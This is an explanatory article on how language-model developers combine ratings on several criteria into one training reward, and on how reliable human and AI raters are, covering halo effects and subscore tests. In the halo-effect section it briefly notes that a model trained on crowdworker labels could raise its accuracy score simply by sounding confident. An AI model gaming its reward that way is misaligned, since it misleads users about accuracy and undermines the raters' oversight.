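# Should ratings on several qualities be combined into one reward?

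## What it means to combine several ratings into one reward

Developers train large language models partly on ratings of answers, given by people or by other models standing in for people. Training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. An answer can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, an answer to a medical question can be accurate but omit half of what the patient needs to know, or cover everything but include advice that would hurt someone. Raters can score each criterion separately, but the standard training algorithms use one number per answer, called the reward. Turning the separate scores into that number is called scalarization, and the formula or procedure used to do it is the combining rule.

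Averaging is the simplest of many rules for combining ratings. Developers also choose when to combine them. They can ask raters for a single overall verdict, so there is no separate scalarization step, or keep the scores apart until a user states some priorities.

### From ratings to training

Much later work builds on a procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Third, the language model produced answers, the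 reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model to raise its scores. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model limited how much the training could exploit the reward model's errors. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The reward model learns from comparisons by predicting which of two answers to a prompt a rater will prefer. If the answers have rewards r and r′, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first is σ(r − r′), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 percent chance, while the higher-reward answer has about a 73 percent chance with a gap of 1 and about 95 percent with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the raters' choices.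 The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. What moves those probabilities is the advantage of an answer, meaning how much better it scored than other answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size sets the strength of the push. PPO estimates the expected score with an additional network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor, does without that network, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

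advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

### What raters record

Pairwise preferences are the sparsest kind of feedback, because a rater only marks the better of two answers and gives no reasons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that converting ratings on a five-point scale into pairs discards the size of the difference, so answers scored 1 and 5 get the same label as answers scored 2 and 3.

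Rating attributes separately keeps more information than a single overall judgment. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the HelpSteer dataset, for which about 200 annotators rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer independently of the others, so the work grew in proportion to the number of answers, whereas the number of possible comparisons grows roughly with its square. The dataset defines a correct answer as one that includes all pertinent facts and no errors, which puts accuracy and completeness on one scale. So some combining happens before anyone writes a formula, when someone decides what counts as a single criterion.

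*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a larger dataset rated by a language model. It contains four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw the four answers to a prompt side by side and wrote a rationale for its scores.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for assessing performance, and the criteria can change from prompt to prompt. In the medical and scientific rubrics of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each prompt has its own list of 7 to 20 items, written by a language model with access to a reference answer. Another model, the judge, marks whether an answer passes or fails each item. Each item has a label that sets its weight: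 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The reward is the total weight of the passed items divided by the total weight of all items. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all items equally, so its reward is the fraction of items passed.

### Three answers, three winners

Suppose a patient asks about a medicine, and raters score three answers from 0 to 1. Answer A is sound and cautious but leaves a lot out. Answer B is mediocre throughout. Answer C is accurate and thorough but includes instructions that could be dangerous without a doctor's supervision.

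| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.3 |

C wins if the reward is an answer's average score, and B wins if it is the lowest score. A wins under a "safety first" rule, which ranks answers by safety and uses the other criteria only to break ties.

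The average is a special case of the weighted sum, the most common combining rule:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the scores on k criteria and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. For example, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses written weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for format and 0.3 for length. The outcome can be quite sensitive to the weights. With equal weights C beats A, but A wins once safety is weighted about a sixth more than each of the other two criteria. B does not win under any set of positive weights.

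An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal because each beats each of the others on some criterion, so their ranking depends on the rule for combining the scores. A fourth answer with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 would not be Pareto optimal, because A equals it on completeness and beats it on both other criteria. One could drop that answer without deciding how much safety matters. The set of Pareto optimal options is called the Pareto front. The same definitions apply to whole policies if one compares their average scores over many prompts.

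The rule for combining ratings affects which responses training reinforces. Suppose A, B and C form one GRPO group. If the reward is the average rating, their advantages are about +0.46, −1.39 and +0.93, so the update makes B less likely and C more likely. If the reward is the minimum, the advantages are about −0.27, +1.34 and −1.07, so the update does the reverse, even though the ratings are the same.

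### Where the combining happens

In InstructGPT, the raters combined the qualities themselves. A contractor ranking answers had to weigh accuracy against completeness and safety, and the reward model was trained only on the resulting ranking. Ouyang and colleagues partly set the rule for this weighing by telling contractors what to prioritize when criteria conflicted. They put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor might well have ranked C first under the training instructions and A first under the evaluation instructions.

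HelpSteer gives a rough idea of how raters combine several qualities into an overall judgment, because its annotators rated each response on helpfulness as well as on four more specific qualities. Wang and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the four specific ratings accounts for 73 percent of the variation in helpfulness ratings. A formula can therefore reproduce much of the raters' overall judgment, though some of the fit may come from their overall impression of a response influencing the specific ratings.

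Cui and colleagues compared an overall verdict with a formula more directly. They trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's scores on four qualities and another on GPT-4's single overall score, with the same additional data for both. Across four datasets of human preferences, the model trained on averaged scores matched people's choices 71.0 percent of the time and the model trained on overall scores 69.9 percent, with most of the gap coming from one dataset. This is weak evidence for separate scoring. GPT-4 was shown the four answers together when it gave separate scores but one at a time when it gave overall scores, which alone could explain the result.

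Developers who have separate scores can combine them in the reward model or just after it. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with five outputs, one per HelpSteer attribute, and computed a "goodness" score of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, giving complexity and verbosity zero weight. They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs. This is a reasonable way to tune a reward model, but it doesn't involve asking people how much each quality should count.

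Weights can also vary with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built a reward model, ArmoRM, that predicts scores on 19 criteria, and added a small network that sets the weights based on the prompt. They reasoned that safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student wants help with algebra. They trained this network on raters' pairwise preferences, so the weighting rule is learned, but one can still see the weights it gives for any prompt.

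Rubrics raise the same issue. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the choice of which criteria to check from the choice of how to turn the verdicts into a number. Gunjal and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and compared two ways of combining the verdicts. In one, a formula added up the weighted verdicts. In the other, the judge model received the whole rubric and returned a single rating from 1 to 10, so it did the combining itself, as a human rater would when giving an overall score. The single rating gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed formula as easier to interpret and control but hard to tune, and say the choice depends on the application.

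Developers can also combine the ratings later, when they compute the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can preserve differences between answers that are lost when the rewards are added first. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail criteria and a group of two answers, one of which fails both. If developers add the rewards and then apply the GRPO formula, the better answer gets the same advantage whether it passed one criterion or two, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the difference. GDPO applies the formula to each criterion separately and then adds the results, so passing both earns twice the advantage of passing one.

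Adding advantages with fixed weights is still scalarization. *DVAO* (2026) shows by derivation that it amounts to taking a weighted sum of the separate training objectives, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) accordingly classes it as implicit reward weighting. Advantages can also be combined without a simple sum. The method in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) has one primary objective, and the auxiliary objectives cannot lift an answer that the primary objective disfavors above one that it favors. If safety were the primary objective, C could not overtake A, however complete C was.

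Combining ratings across training stages is less common. Wang and colleagues did it in HelpSteer2 with direct preference optimization, a method that updates the policy from pairs of better and worse answers without a reinforcement learning loop. They first trained on 7,221 pairs in which the better answer was the one with the higher helpfulness rating. Then they sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 new prompts and trained on the answers with the highest and lowest goodness scores. The second stage changed little, with the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, going from 0.632 to 0.633. They did not compare this sequence with training on the goodness score from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order of stages matters.

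The last possibility is to keep the same weighted sum but let the user set the weights. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, put the weights in the prompt. A user who wants helpful but short answers might enter 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. To teach the model to follow these numbers, they drew many weightings during training, sampled several answers for each, kept the one with the highest weighted sum and trained the model on it. One model can then serve users with different priorities, at least for the two criteria they tested. In the medical example, a user with equal weights would get something like C, and a clinic that doubled the weight on safety would get something like A.

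## How consistently raters score separate criteria

A combining rule does not correct errors in the scores it is given. If a rater gives answer A 0.3 for safety instead of 0.9 because the answer's tone is blunt, the safety-first rule picks the mediocre answer B. Some scoring errors are random, in that the same rater would give a different score next week or a second rater would disagree. Averaging many scores reduces these errors. Other errors come from a rater's general opinion of an answer, which can raise or lower its scores for accuracy, completeness and safety together. Averaging those three scores does not remove the error.

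### The weights inside an overall score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall ratings with separate error labels. The study used 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions). Four language models, now several generations old, wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, self-contradiction, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Because the groups were separate, the list of errors could not influence the overall ratings.

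The team then used Lasso regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. This method fits a weighted sum but penalizes large weights, so criteria with little predictive value get a weight of zero. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered the ratings much less. Four kinds of error got a weight of zero, but they were also the rarest, each appearing in under 1 percent of texts. Harmful content was one of them, so its zero weight doesn't show that raters tolerate harm.

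An overall rating therefore has weights even though nobody chose them. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward attempting an answer much more than getting the facts right, and could not tell this from the ratings alone. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because raters can only penalize errors they notice, and factual errors take work to find. The error labels were also least reliable for factuality, and noise in a label shrinks the weight a regression gives it.

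Asking raters about separate criteria can also change their overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues had the error-checkers give an overall rating too, and for almost every kind of error, those ratings tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. A developer who wants raters to care about factual accuracy could therefore put it on the list, even if the training data will contain only the overall ratings.

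### Agreement between raters

Some criteria are easier to score consistently than others. Hosking and colleagues collected duplicate labels for 200 pairs of texts and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors, which raters must look up facts to find, to 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see in the text.

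The HelpSteer2 dataset shows larger differences. Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer attributes. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared disagreement between raters) / (mean squared disagreement between randomly matched ratings)

Squaring makes a 4-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a 1-point disagreement.

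| Criterion | First ratings | After quality control | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Clearer guidelines, such as on whether annotators should consider earlier turns of a conversation when judging coherence, probably account for part of the improvement. But the team and its contractor also selected for agreement. They collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and finally removed answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. This filtering removed about half of all annotations. The final figures cover only the remaining ratings, and a new annotator would probably agree with those ratings less than they agree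 with each other.

The last filter used only helpfulness scores. It raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness, whose scores are closely correlated, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can disagree because their preferences differ rather than because someone misunderstood the task, so the filter probably removed some real differences of opinion.

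Coherence has a low kappa throughout, but this may be because nearly all the answers were coherent, with a mean score of 3.64 out of 4, rather than because people find coherence hard to judge. Kappa compares annotators' disagreement with the disagreement between randomly matched ratings. When nearly all scores are high, randomly matched ratings differ little, so even small disagreements lower kappa substantially. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that annotators disagreed by about as many points on helpfulness as on coherence.

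Reliability figures for AI judges have the same weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists. The answers were constructed so that the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items on a list rank the answers, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

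When a judge errs in the same direction on several items for one answer, those items appear to agree, which can raise the coefficient. Independent errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered, which brought it back up. Zhu got more useful information from error rates on individual items. Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of the items that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1 percent of those it contained. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer can rewrite those five.

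### Asking the same rater again

People do not always agree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and people can be more reliable than a 68 percent match rate suggests. Someone who picks their favorite 80 percent of the time on each occasion will make matching choices 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

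Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of these judgments are not preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The team looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people score model answers out of 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20 percent of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

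A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words. In 17 percent of cases, an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this inconsistency affected the combined ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

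This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the consistent ones are right. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model. They also point out that repeat questions cannot detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Narrower criteria leave less room for such differences, which is a reason to collect separate scores regardless of how one combines them.

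*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found AI judges more self-consistent than human experts on a matched design, and far more self-consistent than crowdworkers. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, on average, 13.6 percent of AI verdicts changed on a second run at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets the model's output vary at random. The changes were concentrated in certain questions. For 28 percent of all questions, a developer would need to combine 15 or more runs to reach 90 percent reliability.

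Averaging a language model's repeated scores makes them more consistent but doesn't remove its systematic errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam three times each, after registering the hypotheses and analysis. Nine models reached a standard threshold for self-consistency with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of four sets of English essays, the best model came no closer to the human scores than two trained human raters came to each other.

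The most obvious of those mistakes was severity. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest judge scored the same essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Some training methods cancel out a constant difference of this kind. GRPO with a weighted sum, for example, removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. Using the lowest score as the reward is more sensitive to severity, because a judge that is harsher on one criterion can make it the lowest score even for answers that are weaker on another. Severity can also change when a judge is upgraded. Replacing one Claude Sonnet model with its successor lowered the scores by 133 points, so a developer who pooled ratings from both versions would be mixing two scales.

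### Ratings and rankings

Raters can score answers one at a time or choose between them, and the two formats can give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected overall ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They converted the ratings into choices, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two formats gave different results in 59 percent of 500 comparisons by people and 58 percent of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

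These figures make the conflict look larger than it is. In 45 percent of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when most ratings fall in the upper half of a seven-point scale. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14 percent of comparisons. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the remaining mismatch between ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices is about 63 percent. So switching formats seems to have changed the results about as much as switching annotators would have.

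Even so, the format can affect which qualities people notice and how much weight they implicitly give each one. In one example from the study, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers one at a time marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The format people used to judge answers also influenced which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the model trained on choices raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on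 choices and 5.0 for the model trained on ratings. That 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, but training on choices no longer had a large advantage.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* makes a stronger case against scoring answers one at a time. It estimates that a benchmark scored by AI judges can reliably detect a difference between two AI systems only if the difference is at least 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement researchers had reported was 0.28 points. The paper attributes this limit to scoring each answer separately against a rubric, not to the use of AI judges. Raters can still judge each criterion separately by comparing two answers and saying which is more accurate and which is safer. But a comparison shows only the direction of a difference, and most rules for combining criteria also need its size.

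### The halo effect

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters could judge each criterion separately. They included texts that the same model had written for a different prompt. A misplaced text should lose marks for relevance, but its facts are just as true, and raters had been told to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters still marked these texts down for factual errors and self-contradiction, though not for repetition or refusal, which are easy to check at a glance. The researchers suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then assumed that the text contained more errors.

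In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences the scores they give on separate criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, trace the evidence on human raters to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920 and William Cooper's 1981 article "Ubiquitous Halo". Language models show a similar effect. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger a bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the halo effect score averaged 0.34 and was positive for every model. The models are old and they were not rating answers, so this shows only that such models are susceptible.

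An answer's style can also distort its score on a single criterion. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound confident or cautious. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2 percent of the confident answers and 7.1 percent of the cautious ones. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves and found errors in 24.6 percent of the confident answers and 12.5 percent of the cautious ones. The crowdworkers had missed most of the errors and wrongly judged the confident answers to be more accurate. The researchers' percentages are rough, because they checked only 300 answers across five styles and knew what they were testing, but the crowdworkers' error is large. Even when accuracy is scored separately, a model trained on these labels could raise its score by sounding confident.

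Halo is hard to measure because good answers are often good in several ways, so a rater's scores on different criteria can rise and fall together without it. A student who argues well probably also writes grammatically, so even a perfect rater's scores for argument and grammar would correlate. Sunkavalli found that the five scores on the Brazilian exam correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 for the AI judges and 0.64 for the human scores, and does not treat these figures as evidence of halo.

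Sunkavalli instead removes the essay's general quality first. A statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, predicts each score from how good the essay is, how severe the judge is and how hard the criterion is. Leaving out a term for repeated runs, it has the form:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for level k

Here Pₖ is the chance that the judge awards level k. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument, but the judge gives 160 for both. One such case could be chance. If the judge's residuals for grammar and argument rise and fall together across hundreds of essays, the judge's opinion of the whole essay is probably affecting both scores. Halo is the average correlation between residuals on different criteria.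 It cannot show whether the judge's overall opinion is wrong, because a judge who correctly saw more merit in an essay than everyone else would produce the same pattern.

The audit made two comparisons with trained human raters, and they gave opposite results.

| Comparison | AI judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one essay set, 0.26 on another |
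| Same essays and rubric, first set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and rubric, second set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli first compared the AI judges' scores on Portuguese essays with human scores on English ones, and the judges showed slightly more halo. This was the only comparison planned in advance. After a reviewer objected that the essays and rubrics differed, Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays as the two human raters and fitted one statistical model to both sets of scores. In this second comparison, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the stronger halo.

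The human raters' scores were identical in both comparisons, yet their estimated halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. The only change was that the model also included the AI judges' scores. A likely explanation is that the model estimates an essay's quality from all its raters. With only two humans, that estimate largely reflects their own general impressions, but adding eleven AI judges makes it reflect the judges' consensus, so any impression the humans don't share with the judges is counted as halo. If so, the second comparison may be unfair to the humans. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and warns against comparing halo figures from studies that use different essays, rubrics or calibrations.

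### One criterion at a time

A judge that sees only one criterion has less opportunity to copy a score from one criterion to the next. Sunkavalli tested this by having six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays on each of the five criteria in a separate request. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges had a smaller halo. This comparison avoids the calibration problem better than the one with humans, because the judges and essays were the same in both conditions. The test was exploratory, though, and measured the correlation between scores, not their accuracy.

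One can estimate what such a reduction would be worth to a developer who averages the scores. If k scores have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ, the error in their average has variance:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With five criteria and a correlation of 0.31 between their residuals, the average has 45 percent of the error variance of a single score. With a correlation of 0.16 it has 33 percent, and with independent errors it would have 20 percent. Halving the halo would thus remove about a quarter of the error variance in the combined score, provided that the residuals are errors. It would also help a developer who uses the minimum score, because that rule relies on the lowest score being low because of a weakness on that criterion, which halo obscures.

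Rao and Callison-Burch tried both approaches on a broader range of material, including chatbot replies, student essays and dialogues. They wanted to learn whether cheap classifier-like models could replace AI judges that write out their reasoning. Three AI judges scored about 5,000 combinations of answer and criterion, first with one criterion per request and then with the whole rubric at once. The main conclusions were the same with both methods. The classifiers were often about as accurate as the AI judges, and both tended to make the same mistakes. Scoring criteria separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost much less, so a developer worried about halo can guard against it fairly cheaply.

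Using one criterion per request will not make AI judges' scores match human ones. On a sample of HelpSteer2 answers scored this way, the three AI judges and one of the classifiers agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.66, but with the human ratings at only 0.31. The three judges matched the human score exactly 39 to 55 percent of the time. A baseline that always gave the same score matched it 60 percent of the time, because so many of the human scores are the same. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unwritten conventions among the human raters could explain some of the gap, since the judges scored lower than people did on most of their datasets. As with severity, that part of the gap would not affect a weighted sum under GRPO if it were constant.

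At the other extreme, a judge's separate scores can be nearly interchangeable. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined judges that gave both criterion scores and an overall verdict on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Scores on most of the criteria correlated above 0.93. Raw correlations can't show how much of this is halo, but when they are this high, a developer learns little more from several scores than from one.

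Feuer and colleagues also measured "schematic adherence", the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation, which fits the verdict first as a weighted sum of the scores, then with their squares and products added, and keeps the better fit. The share ranged from 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74 percent for GPT-4o-mini, close to the 73 percent for HelpSteer's human annotators. A low share means that the verdict depends on noise or on something outside the rubric. With a high share, the judge may have based its verdict on the criteria, or it may have reached a verdict first and then scored the criteria to match.

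## Whether the criteria are distinct and whether they conflict

Even when the halo effect is small, scores on different criteria can overlap so much that a developer has to decide whether they are worth collecting separately. But training on one criterion can lower scores on another, even if the two rise and fall together across a set of ratings.

### When a separate score adds information

Exam designers face a similar decision when they consider reporting a mathematics score and a science score, called subscores, alongside the total. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for this, and Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the test that came out of that work. It relies on the idea of a true score, roughly the average a person would get over many equivalent exams. An observed score is the true score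 plus error, and its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. The test keeps a subscore if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does:

reliability of subscore > (correlation of true subscore with true total)² × reliability of total

Each side is the proportion by which a prediction reduces the mean squared error, compared with guessing the average for everyone. For a linear prediction, this proportion equals the squared correlation between the predictor and what it predicts. The left side is therefore the subscore's reliability, which is the squared correlation between the observed subscore and its true score. The total is less accurate because it contains some noise and would partly reflect other subjects even without noise.

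Suppose raters score answers on several criteria and the total has a reliability of 0.85. The accuracy score has a reliability of 0.60, and true accuracy correlates at 0.95 with the true total. The right side is 0.95² × 0.85 = 0.77, which is above 0.60, so accuracy fails the test. The total is a better guide to how accurate an answer is than the accuracy score itself. Now suppose the safety score has a reliability of 0.70, and true safety correlates at 0.50 with the true total. The right side is 0.50² × 0.85 = 0.21, which is well below 0.70, so safety passes, and a developer who kept only the total would lose most of the information about safety.

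Few exam subscores pass. Sinharay and colleagues describe an exam for future primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Mathematics passed, with 0.85 against 0.76, but the other three subjects failed. In a survey of 25 exams, 16 had no subscore that passed. Simulations suggested that a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, worked through 12 subscores from two professional exams, and four passed. They also offer a shortcut, in which a subscore is worth reporting if this sum exceeds 1:

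1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × true correlation with the rest of the exam

Rubrics for language models usually have fewer items than these exams. If the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues were split among three criteria, each criterion would have about two to seven items. To show how useful short subscores are, Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' exam into equivalent versions with ten questions per subject. The science score on one version had a correlation of 0.42 with the science score on a second version, but 0.50 with the second version's combined mathematics and science score.

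Noise matters less in training than in an exam report, because a student gets only one report, while a model learns from thousands of scored answers and random errors partly cancel. But averaging doesn't remove overlap between criteria. Sinharay and colleagues warn that even subscores averaged over a whole institution can add no information beyond the average total score.

When a subscore fails, they suggest estimating the true subscore from both the observed subscore and the total. In the teachers' exam, this raised the accuracy of the science estimate from 0.72 to 0.83. The drawback of using such an estimate in a reward is that it pulls unusual scores toward the total. For example, Answer C, the thorough answer with dangerous instructions, scored 0.3 on safety, but its estimated safety would be higher because it is accurate and complete. The higher estimate is an improvement if the rater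 made a mistake, but not if the instructions really are dangerous.

### Noise and shared errors

It is tempting to skip the test and simply check whether two scores correlate strongly. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (2017) shows how this can mislead. In one university exam, scores for factual knowledge and conceptual understanding correlated at only 0.54, which looks like two distinct abilities. But the scores had reliabilities of 0.52 and 0.58, and noise lowers correlations. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for this:

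0.54 / √(0.52 × 0.58) = 0.98

So nearly all of the apparent difference between the two abilities was noise, and both subscores failed the test.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Haberman's test assumes that errors on different subscores are unrelated, which is reasonable when each subscore comes from different questions. That assumption is doubtful when one rater scores the same answer on every criterion, because halo pushes all of those scores in the same direction. Suppose two criteria each have a reliability of 0.60, their true scores correlate at 0.50, and halo makes their errors correlate at 0.30. The sum of the two scores then explains 48 percent of the variation in either true score. Both criteria pass, because their reliability of 0.60 exceeds that threshold of 0.48. A developer who assumes unrelated errors would attribute the extra correlation to the criteria, estimate a true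 correlation of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.61, and conclude that both criteria fail.

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, measured how much shared raters inflate correlations between traits. Trained raters scored 2,000 school essays on development, organization, voice and conventions. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when a different group of raters scored each trait, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters scored all four. If we correct for noise as above, allowing for each score being the sum of two raters' scores, the correlation between development and organization is about 0.84 with separate raters and 1.17 with shared ones. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the second figure is a clear sign of shared errors.

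A developer can reduce this problem by correlating one rater's accuracy scores with a different rater's safety scores. This removes the effect of one rater's personal impression, but not the effect of a bias most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone.

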